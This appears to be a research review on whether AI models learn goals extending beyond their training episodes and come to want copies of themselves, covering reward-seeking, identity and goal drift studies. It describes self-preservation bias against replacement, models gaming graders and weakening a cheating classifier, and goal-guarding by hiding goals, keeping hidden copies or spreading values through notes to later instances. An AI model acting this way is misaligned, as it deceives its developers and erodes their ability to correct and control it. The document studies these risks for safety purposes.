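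Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes goals confined to a training episode from goals that extend beyond it. Suppose developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within those ten minutes, or to want coins over all time. The score won't show which goal it learned if nothing the model does in the ten minutes affects how many coins it can get later. The second is a beyond-episode goal, because it concerns results after the period that training directly pushes the model to care about. If coins collected by a copy count, only the second goal gives the model a use for a copy that keeps collecting after the ten minutes end.

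Carlsmith saw reasons to expect both goals that end with the episode and goals that extend past it. A time limit is an extra condition that a goal may not include. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care, after the time is up, whether the problem gets solved. It may also measure time in words or keystrokes, so that a limit learned in training covers a much longer period in real use. But training penalises any model that gives up reward for the sake of later results. A model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century gets a low score.

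Developers can deliberately set up such choices by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in return for more later, and penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith expected this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might refuse the offer to keep training from changing its goal.

### Where an episode ends

Developers may call a game or a conversation an episode, but training can reward a model for sacrificing one game to do better in the next. Carlsmith therefore distinguished the unit that developers call an episode from the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences. That period can't extend beyond the end of training, because later events can't affect the weights that training produced. It may be much shorter, but developers have to study the training process to find out.

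One of his examples resembles a decision about copying. Each day, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Krueger and colleagues tried this with simple agents in 2020. Agents trained with policy gradients, a common type of algorithm, learned to take the 1 unit. Those trained with Q-learning, another type, sometimes learned to give almost 90 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had set the algorithm to ignore rewards from later days.

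Policy gradients respond to the difference in reward between the two actions on a given day, and taking always earns 1 more than giving, whatever the previous day's agent did. Q-learning instead tracks the average reward that has followed each action. Suppose an agent that has been taking now gives for ten days and then takes for ten days. Giving earns 0 on the first day and 10 on each of the other nine, an average of 9. Taking earns 11 on the first day, because the previous day's agent gave, and 1 on each of the other nine, an average of 2. Giving has the higher average, so the agent can learn to sacrifice its own reward for its successor.

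The way developers choose between models can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagined a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, after which the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice early games to prepare for the last one. MONA and BoMAI are designed to rule out such incentives, but an ordinary training process may contain them without anyone noticing.

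### Models that want reward

The scope of a goal is especially important for models whose goal is reward itself, and there is evidence that training can make models pay more attention to what their graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late version of a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

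To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the compact form. It grew during a training run of OpenAI's o3, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed near zero. In a separate check on gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for a version trained to exploit its graders.

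These results don't show whether the model cares only about its current score or about every instance's score. The grader in the documents judges the answer the model is about to give, so the model would behave the same way in either case. The results also don't show whether the model wants approval as an end in itself or as a way to protect another goal.

In March 2026, Mallen and a co-author analysed which kind of reward-seeker training is likely to produce. An on-episode reward-seeker wants a high score only for its current episode, so it would copy itself only if that raised its current score. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for a larger "self", such as all instances with the same weights, so it might also copy itself to help other instances.

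However, a copy doesn't automatically earn reward. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* treats having the same weights and sharing the same reward as separate kinds of sameness. An unauthorised copy on a rented server has the same weights as the original, but no grader scores its work, so it earns no reward. A beyond-episode reward-seeker could still use the copy to tamper with the graders that score other instances, or to run its own grader that gives high scores. But it has a less direct reason to copy itself than a model that wants translated documents, which a copy can produce anywhere.

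Training might also produce other motives close to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI that wants training to reinforce each individual action, which is an even narrower goal than reward for the episode. It also describes an AI that wants developers to deploy it, regardless of its reward. If this second AI counts every running instance as a deployment, it has a direct reason to want more of them. If it counts only official deployments, it has no reason to want a hidden copy for its own sake.

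### What a model learns about itself beforehand

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text. Mallen and a co-author note that this text tends to refer to an AI in the singular, by the model's name, even when thousands of instances are running. Developers may then train the model to have a consistent character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If every instance plays the same Assistant, "my reward" could easily mean the Assistant's reward in all of its conversations.

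That argument concerns a starting point, which may be weak. Most of the training text comes from humans, who have one body and one continuous stream of experience. A model that borrows its idea of a self from them might identify with a single conversation. Mallen and the co-author report that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which would make little sense if it identified only with its weights. They think later training can probably change models' ideas of themselves easily.

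### When one instance can help another

Training can discourage a model from caring about other instances only if it gives the model chances to help them that would lower its own score. Suppose two instances repair different parts of a program. If each works only on its own part, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.5. If the first spends some of its time helping the second, the first scores 0.7 and the second 0.8.

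| How the grader scores | First instance's score without helping | First instance's score if it helps | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part separately | 0.8 | 0.7 | Discourages helping |
| Both get the average | 0.65 | 0.75 | Encourages helping |

If the two instances are scored separately, the second instance's improvement reinforces only the second instance's actions. Mallen and a co-author expect developers to score parts separately because that gives more precise feedback on each action. They also expect training on shared programs to become more common, which would put more pressure on models to care only about their own episode.

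Another of their examples is confessions, a method in which a model must honestly describe, in a separate episode, how it behaved in an earlier one. Suppose it earned a high score in the earlier episode by exploiting a fault in the tests. An on-episode reward-seeker has no reason to hide this, because its reward now depends only on honesty. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might hide it so that the developers don't repair the fault and deprive later instances of an easy reward, but doing so would lower its score for the confession.

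A model might also use an episode to influence later ones, for example by leaving clues for future instances or tampering with a grader. This leaves fewer actions for the task, and a monitor may catch it. Training therefore tends to discourage this, even if it makes reward easier to get later.

None of this applies if each instance works alone and can't affect the others. A model could then care about all its instances without ever losing reward for it. Mallen and the co-author think many current training setups are close to this. Isolating instances prevents them from co-operating in training, but it also means that training doesn't test whether the model cares about its other instances.

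### Protecting a goal from training

Penalising a beyond-episode reward-seeker for helping other instances might make it care less about them. The penalty might also teach it goal-guarding, which here means that it stops helping them during training so that training doesn't change its goal.

In the example of the program, helping raises the two instances' combined score from 1.3 to 1.5, so a model that cares about both gains 0.2. Suppose that each time it helps, there is a probability p that training will remove its concern for other instances, and that it expects n similar opportunities after training. By helping now, it gains 0.2 but loses an average of p × n × 0.2, so it should hold back if p × n is greater than 1. At a 1 per cent risk, that means more than a hundred later opportunities, and a widely used model could expect far more.

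The strategy works only if good behaviour preserves the goal, and Carlsmith doubted that it always would. Training keeps adjusting a model that already performs well, and once the model behaves the same way whatever its long-term goal is, that goal could drift. A hidden copy would preserve the goal more reliably, and a single inactive copy might be enough. Goal-guarding is therefore one of the clearest reasons for a beyond-episode reward-seeker to copy itself.

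Training might also actively extend a goal beyond the episode. Carlsmith imagined a model that wants to satisfy its curiosity during the current episode, which sometimes distracts it from its task. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity over the long term, it might do its task well for now to survive training, and so earn more reward. But training changes the weights in tiny steps, and each step generally has to raise the reward. Making the model look slightly further ahead might not raise the reward if the model still had no hope of escaping retraining. Carlsmith compared the change to making someone who mainly wants to spend time with his family care about the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. He thought it looked difficult but didn't rule it out.

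Mallen and a co-author think goal-guarding is in some ways harder for reward-seekers than for a model that wants, say, paperclips. The paperclip model can do little for its goal during training, so it loses nothing by waiting. By contrast, a beyond-episode reward-seeker is constantly tempted to act on its goal during training, for example by covering up for another instance. Its goal is also very close to seeking reward within the episode, so training may need to change only its idea of "self". If it cares about other instances but only about the near future, it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

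They also see advantages for a model that manages to hide its goal. Getting reward already requires it to understand its graders, which gives it much of the information it needs to deceive them. It also has a reason to pass safety tests, since developers might otherwise withdraw it. An on-episode reward-seeker lacks that reason because its goal doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it later. Developers who keep only the models that pass might therefore select for models that hide their goals.

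| What the reward-seeking model wants | Credence | How a copy could help |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | 55% | By raising the current score |
| Reward for other instances too, and it hides this during training | 25% | By preserving the goal, or by raising other instances' rewards |
| Reward for other instances too, without hiding it | 20% | By raising other instances' rewards |

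The credences are tentative judgements about models in the near future, not experimental results. They cover only these three types, so they don't include the chance that a model isn't a reward-seeker. Even among these types, on-episode reward-seeking gets only slightly more credence than the other two combined, which is too small a lead for a developer to rely on.

### Delegating to oneself

Alex Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research and one of Højmark's co-authors, has argued in an online comment that some common kinds of training push models towards a goal shared across instances. An agent with a large job may start other instances of itself to do parts of it. During a long job, it may also run out of context, so it writes a summary, clears the context and continues from the summary. In both cases, the agent does better if the instances treat the job as a common project.

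Suppose one instance plans a repair, three others carry out parts of it, and the grader scores only the finished program. An instance trying to look productive might claim the easiest part or leave a mistake its successor needs to know about out of its summary. Training would penalise this because it would lower the final score. Meinke expects that training of this kind is currently much more common than training in which instances compete.

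This weakens the case for goals limited to one instance more than the case for goals limited to one episode. Because all the instances contribute to one score, a model could learn a goal that covers every instance working on the present job but nothing after the job ends. It would have no use for a successor after the job, but it would have learned that starting more instances of itself is a normal way to get work done, and it would treat them as colleagues rather than rivals. It could therefore be more likely to copy itself during a job than a model whose goal has no time limit but concerns only one instance.

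Meinke also thinks that learning from text may favour goals about the real world over goals about the current episode. He cites an experiment on a model trained to exploit its graders. When researchers asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such cheating, it reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without anyone noticing. The classifier wouldn't have scored the model in that episode, so weakening it could only help other instances or later episodes. Meinke concluded that the model at least partly valued reward for future instances of itself, but called this mild evidence.

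The researchers had built that model to study cheating, so its behavior is weak evidence of how often such goals arise in ordinary training. The model may also have learned a general hostility to anything that catches cheating, without any concern for who benefits. And it tried to help instances that the developers were going to run anyway, which is different from wanting more instances to exist.

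### What counts as itself

*The Artificial Self* (2026) describes several things an AI could reasonably regard as itself. Each gives the AI something different to preserve, and so a different reason to make copies.

| What the AI regards as itself | What it might try to preserve | Use of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The conversation and its context | None, unless the copy continues the same conversation |
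| The weights | The stored weights, unchanged | One backup may be enough |
| A persona | Its character in later models | Limited, since transcripts in the next model's training data may work better |
| A family of models | The line of successors | None, if a successor is on the way |
| All running instances together | The group, even at the expense of some members | Possibly many, if a larger group is better |

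Identifying with all instances therefore doesn't by itself make a model want more of them. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes which self a system has from how many systems have that self. A model may care about every instance that exists and still be indifferent to whether there are ten or ten thousand. It has a reason to copy itself only if another part of its goal provides one, such as wanting the instances' total reward to be as high as possible.

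Experiments in *The Artificial Self* suggest that models generally prefer coherent identities, but different models lean towards different ones. Telling a model to adopt a different identity could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, gave models self-contradictory identities in their instructions and then offered them coherent ones. Models could consistently prefer to keep the contradictory identity, although this preference was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

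The experiments assigned these identities in the prompt, so they show how easily a model adopts one but not which identity training instils. Operators could use this flexibility to tell an agent that it is one of many interchangeable workers and needn't mind being stopped. But a document the agent happens to read might also persuade it that it is something larger than one worker.

### Choosing between oneself and a replacement

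In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's judgement changes when its own replacement is at stake. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company has to decide whether to replace its current AI system with a new one. Each scenario gave both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the new system was better on average by up to 5 percentage points. Every model judged each scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the new one.

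A consistent model gives the same recommendation in both roles, whether or not it thinks the improvement is worth the trouble. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends the system it is playing in both roles.

Of 23 models, 13 had rates above 40 per cent and 5 above 60 per cent. The highest was 77.7 per cent, for a version of Grok 4 that answers without extended reasoning, and the lowest was 3.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better. When playing the current system, models often cited switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when playing the other role.

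Migliarini and colleagues also changed the instructions for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering.

| Added instruction or information | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's utility above personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
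| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The third row is the most relevant to identity. Both versions resisted replacement less when the new model was a continuation of the old one, as we would expect if they counted a close successor as partly themselves. For the version without extended reasoning, the fall of about 9 points is much larger than the normal variation between runs. The version with extended reasoning fell by 16.5 points, but its baseline had a standard deviation of almost 15 points, so this is weaker evidence than the size of the fall suggests.

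In another test with real products, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent of the time. This could reflect identification with its model family or a preference for the same company's products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any replacement, including some with lower scores, so its low self-preservation rate may come from excessive deference rather than good judgement.

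The benchmark measures resistance to replacement, and none of its scenarios lets a model copy itself. The closest is the role of the new system, in which a model can recommend its own installation. If models had a goal of running more copies of themselves, we might expect them to recommend installation even when the improvement was too small to justify it. But when Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral role, models made largely the same recommendations in that role as they did when playing the new system. Most of the bias came from the role of the current system, in which models defended a position they had been told they held. This gives little sign that they aimed to spread.

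The models may also have been playing a role. A prompt that says "you are the current system" might lead a model to argue like an employee whose job is at risk. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures choices, not motives. They also found that models with extended reasoning sometimes noticed they were being tested, which might have lowered their rates.

### Notes from one instance to the next

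Even if training limits a goal to one episode, the goal may not stay limited once people use the model. Many agents keep notes for later instances in a shared memory, and they can also leave messages in the programs they work on. Mallen and a co-author suggest that such notes could turn an agent that seeks reward only within the current episode into one that seeks reward beyond it. Both goals lead to nearly the same actions within an episode, so an instance might have no reason to resist the change.

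The spread of values from one instance to its successors favours longer-term goals. An instance with a long-term goal gains by persuading its successors to share it, because each one it persuades will work for that goal, while an instance that cares only about its own episode gains nothing. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* makes this argument specifically about long-term memory.

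Suppose an instance with a long-term goal leaves notes that persuade an average of 1.5 later instances to adopt the goal, and each of these persuades another 1.5 on average. The tenth round alone then adds about 58 converts. If the average is 0.8, the spread dies out after reaching about five instances in total, counting the first. Developers may therefore not need to block every note, as long as they block enough to keep the average below one.

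Import AI (2026) describes a similar case from a Google DeepMind study, in which a hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. Their instructions forbade any attempt to bypass the checking of their proofs, but a method of exploiting the grading spread among them through a shared library. However, the agents passed on a technique, and an agent can adopt a technique that raises its own score without caring about other agents' scores.

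An instance that can persuade others in this way has less need to copy itself. The operators have already started the other instances and supplied their computing power, so it gains workers without finding hardware or hiding a new process. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* also considers the reverse order, in which an instance first starts an unauthorised deployment and then uses it to alter the instructions or memories of others. A developer who only counted running instances might notice the extra process from an unauthorised deployment, but persuading existing instances would not change the count.

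## Whether training can limit how much an agent wants, and whether the limit lasts

Developers might also try to limit how much a model wants by capping the reward in training, so that the model gains nothing by producing more once it reaches the cap. But this doesn't guarantee that the model's goal will be limited, because a model with an open-ended goal can earn the same score.

### A ceiling on the reward

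Suppose developers train the agent that keeps a clinic stocked with vaccine. Its reward is the number of doses in the refrigerator divided by 1,000, capped at 1, and the refrigerator holds exactly 1,000 doses. An agent that wants 1,000 doses and an agent that wants as many as possible both fill the refrigerator and earn a reward of 1. They behave differently only after training, when the clinic gives them a warehouse. The first agent still stops at 1,000 doses, while the second keeps ordering and could use copies of itself to find more suppliers.

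A bigger refrigerator in training wouldn't favor the limited goal over the open-ended one, because 5,000 doses earn the same reward as 1,000. Capping the reward removes the pressure towards an open-ended goal but doesn't create pressure against one.

The developers could instead subtract 0.0001 for every dose above 1,000, which makes the reward homeostatic.

| What the agent wants | Capped reward | Reward with a penalty for surplus |
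|---|---|---|
| 1,000 doses | 1 | 1 |
| As many doses as possible (it orders 5,000) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 doses in this refrigerator and as many as possible elsewhere | 1 | 1 |

The penalty counts against the second goal but not the third, because the grader checks only the refrigerator. Developers can rule out more goals of this kind by counting the doses in other places too, but only in the places they think of. A model might also learn to want the reward itself and, like Bostrom's paperclip agent, keep looking for ways to make a full reward slightly more certain.

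### Rewards with diminishing returns

When a goal has no natural target, developers can use a concave reward, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) suggest that such rewards would teach language models to balance several objectives. They suspect that current training simply adds up the scores for different objectives.

Suppose an agent divides ten hours between two jobs. If each hour earns one point, the agent earns 10 points however it divides the time, so training doesn't discourage it from neglecting one of the jobs. If the score for each job is instead the square root of the hours spent on it, the agent earns 3.2 points by spending all ten hours on one job and 4.5 by dividing them equally.

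A concave reward can increase without limit. The square root of hours worked does, so an agent that valued work this way would still gain from every additional copy if copying had no downside for the agent.

### Holding a quantity near a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether existing models could pursue limited goals over a long run, without training any themselves. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in sets of ten trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model received the current state and its latest rewards as text and replied with how much to consume or harvest.

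Both models largely succeeded at holding one quantity near a target, and in the rare failures the quantity did not grow uncontrollably. When they had to hold two quantities near 100 each, both models often drove one of them far above that target. In another task, the models divided up to ten units per step between two objectives with diminishing returns, and both tended to put everything into one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to classify the failures rather than rank the models, so they published examples and raw logs but no overall failure rates.

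| Model and task | When the runaway began | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 42 | Second quantity 227 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 8, accelerating from step 31 | Second quantity 10,978 above target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, diminishing returns | Step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, diminishing returns, with advice to balance | Step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

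The published numbers from these trials fit better with the models having lost track of what they were doing than with their goals having changed. In the accelerating trial, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of the second quantity by five each time, from 15 to 20, 25 and eventually 325. But whenever the first quantity fell too low, the model topped it up by about the right amount and took none of the second, although supplies were unlimited. A model that wanted as much as possible of the second quantity would have taken both.

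In the trial where consumption ran away at step 42, the model's last choices included 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, in that order. A maximiser would not have reduced its consumption, and a model trying to return to the target would have stopped consuming altogether. In the two trials with diminishing returns, GPT-4o mini similarly began by giving the first objective 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 units, and it stayed at 0. In all three trials, the model seems to have continued a series of numbers.

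A later version of *BioBlue* proposes much the same explanation, that models increasingly copy the pattern of their recent actions instead of following their instructions. It does not explain why this happened only with more than one objective. The context window was far from full, so the models had not run out of room for their instructions. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover after such a change, and that explicit advice to balance the objectives helped but did not prevent every failure.

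An agent could make too many copies in the same way. If it started one instance in each of the last ten steps, it might start another in the next, even if it had no purpose for the copies. Clearing its context might be enough to stop it, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal would start making copies again. Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so the failure may be less common in current ones.

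In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language model agents tended to use up a shared supply of apples, while human groups kept theirs from running out. But a group can exhaust a shared supply simply by failing to coordinate, even if no agent in it has an unlimited goal.

### Training models to be cautious with resources

Several experiments in 2026 trained models to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. The target was the bounded function that Thornley and MacAskill proposed, u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), or an equivalent one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* found that caution learned from gambles with small prizes carried over only partly to gambles with astronomically large ones, and how far depended on the training method. A reward model, trained to grade answers, did better and preferred cautious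 reasoning in 99.6 per cent of comparisons. It therefore seems much easier for a model to recognise the intended caution than to act on it consistently.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing risk aversion to a model instead of demonstrating it. They wrote short first-person descriptions, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave a description to a frozen copy of the model as instructions, then trained the model to answer as that copy would, but without the instructions. They did this with four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. The training questions did not use the test's format, which was a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

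The two Gemma models learned to behave almost exactly like their instructed copies, while the two Qwen models learned much less from the average description. The researchers also changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task or requiring the model to act through a software tool. With the best description, the Qwen models chose correctly in 90 and 95 per cent of these cases, compared with 46 to 57 per cent when trained on examples in the test's original format. For the Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well. On all four models, descriptions of what the model is like ("I am risk-averse") worked better than rules for what to do in certain situations.

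For the Gemma models, the caution also carried over strongly from money to hours of computing time, which an agent needs to run copies. But caution can make a backup copy more attractive. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of crashing and losing $500 in earnings, and a backup would reduce that risk to 1 per cent. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to $45 for the backup, the amount it adds to expected earnings. An agent with the target utility function would pay up to about $185. The training therefore gives an agent less reason to take risks to expand, but more reason to insure itself against losses.

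An agent can also be too cautious. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a choice between cooperating, for a 51 per cent chance of $394, and stealing, for a 99 per cent chance of $10. An agent with the target function cooperates, but it would steal if the 0.01 in the function were 0.1. The $10 might pay for enough storage to keep a hidden backup. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to check whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

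The training also had side effects. All four models expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which would tend to make long-lasting backups less valuable to them. Their answers to questions about survival shifted in different directions, and their interest in gaining power changed only modestly.

None of these experiments measured whether a model wanted copies of itself. A direct test could train otherwise identical models with uncapped, capped and homeostatic rewards, let each start extra instances free of charge after it had produced enough, and count how many it started. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' experiments with overloaded services came closest, but they compared existing models and did not vary the training.

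Models are also somewhat cautious without special training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, which is how much of a gamble's average value a model will give up for a guaranteed payment. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes to about 15 per cent at $10 million. For GPT 5.6 Sol, it rose from near zero to about 8 per cent.

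This is far less caution than the training aims for. At a 15 per cent premium, a model would want at least $8.5 million for certain to give up an even chance of $20 million, while an agent with the target function would accept about $69. The results also mean that a test with small sums can be a poor guide to how a model will behave when more is at stake.

### Learning a wider goal than the reward required

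A limited goal could become open-ended in several ways, and the earliest can happen during training. If a reward fits both "1,000 doses" and "as many doses as possible", something other than the reward must determine which goal the model learns, perhaps what it learned before or which goal is easier to represent.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that earlier training matters. Before giving models the usual alignment training, the researchers trained them on documents about a "Model Spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Developers of the vaccine agent might therefore use such documents to explain that the clinic wants enough doses and no more, which could favour the limited goal even though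 the reward does not.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied how far good behaviour carries over from training to other situations. Its main test was a set of fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on this test to about zero. Training them on cases like those in the test also improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits. Teaching an agent why people don't want more than they need may therefore do more to limit its goal than a thousand stock-keeping exercises that train it to stop at the right number.

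A limit would also have to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues gave models with different amounts of alignment training a further round of reinforcement learning, and the models that were better aligned before it were still better aligned afterward. But that round was meant to make models harmless. In a separate project on automating alignment training, Anthropic did not test whether the gains lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Training that rewards a model for producing ever more code might erode a limit it learned earlier.

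The best reason to doubt this route is that language models have already learned what "enough" means. Their training data includes many requests for a certain amount of something, and few of the people who made them wanted as much as possible. It would be strange for such a model to learn from a request for 1,000 doses that it should produce as many as it can. And if the training fails to carry over to a new situation, the model may behave as it would have without that training, rather than gain an open-ended goal.

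### Drift during a long run

An agent's goal can also change while it works, even though its weights stay the same. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a final goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but told it to pursue profit first as a means to that end. The agent had to notice when it had earned enough, which in one example was when the fund was worth more than $5 billion, and then switch to the final goal.

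An agent that keeps pursuing profit after that point treats a limited instrumental goal as an open-ended one. Arike and colleagues scored this drift from 0 (the agent invests as it would have without the profit phase) to 1 (complete drift). They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 steps, and its failures to sell showed only slight drift.

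All the agents drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, mostly bought the right stocks after the switch but often kept the profitable, polluting ones it already had. An agent that starts ten copies to meet a deadline could make the same mistake by leaving them running after the deadline, even if it starts no more.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single long message that repeated one token. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agents' own messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of such messages. They concluded that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but called the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

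*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the work with newer models. Under pressure to abandon a profit goal, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to it for 30 steps with at most minor lapses. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the versions of the fund experiment. An agent that copies itself and gives the copy its full work record could therefore pass on its drift.

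Goal drift can also affect agents that check one another's work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. The paper describes a verifying agent that gave too much weight to accepting only answers beyond doubt. Such an agent would have reason to keep running checks, even if the overall task required only a reasonably reliable answer.

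If agents rarely recover from drift, even a small risk of it adds up. With a 1 per cent chance of drifting at each step and no recovery, an agent has a 63 per cent chance of drifting within 100 steps, and on average 37 per cent of its steps come after drifting. If operators restart it with a clean context every 20 steps, that average falls to 10 per cent, but restarting doesn't remove a copy that the agent has already started on another machine.

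The goals in these experiments are instructions in the prompt, and Arike and colleagues did not test goals that models had acquired in training. An agent that imitates its own earlier purchases may not want anything new. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for its goal at the end of the hardest runs, it usually stated the wrong one. Its goal may have changed, or it may have inferred an answer from its long record of buying profitable stocks. Unclear instructions also played a part. GPT-5-mini complied imperfectly until Menon and colleagues told agents explicitly that the budget they had to use included the stocks they already held, and then it complied consistently.

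### Reconsidering what a goal implies

A capable agent might also widen its goal by thinking about it. The vaccine agent could ask why the clinic wants 1,000 doses and conclude that the real purpose is to protect people from disease. That purpose is open-ended, since there are always more people to protect. Many limited tasks serve open-ended purposes like this, and an agent that often has to work out what its users mean has practice looking for them.

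Thinking about the purpose could just as easily make the limit stricter. The clinic also has a budget, other patients and a manager who decides how much to order, so an agent that understood this would have good reasons to stop at 1,000. Whether reflection widens the goal depends on which of the clinic's purposes the agent adopts as its own.

An agent that is risk-averse about money can reach a different conclusion on reflection if there are other instances of it. Suppose a hundred instances each choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100. If an agent's utility is the square root of its money and it considers only its own choice, it takes the $40. But if it realises that all hundred instances will choose alike, and counts their money as its own, it compares $4,000 for certain with a total that will probably be close to $5,000. It now prefers the gambles, so in practice it is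 almost risk-neutral even though its utility function hasn't changed.

Dhoot and colleagues mention this danger for agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what their copies will do. The danger doesn't arise with the exact function they trained for. One such gamble is worth about $38 to the agent, and a hundred independent ones are worth a hundred times as much, about $3,800, so the agent still prefers the certain $4,000. *Risk-Averse AIs* also suggests that agents with this kind of function would keep it after reflection. However, trained models only approximate the function, and an approximation may not have this property.

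Reflection may not change what an agent wants. A person who learns that humans evolved a taste for sugar when food was scarce doesn't stop liking sugar. Similarly, a model may be able to explain where its goals came from and still act on them. An agent that judges a possible change by its present goal also has no reason to replace a limited goal with an open-ended one. The limit is less likely to last if the goal was never clear, because the agent could widen the goal while believing it was only working out what the goal had always meant.

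There is little direct evidence on this. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation could move from a subgoal back to the goal it serves, which is a related skill, but not whether they would revise their highest goals. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents had no task. Some considered philosophical questions about themselves, but none tried to continue beyond the end of its session or wrote anything negative about existing in separate cycles. The agents could only observe and communicate, so they had little opportunity to copy themselves, but they could have written that they wanted to continue.
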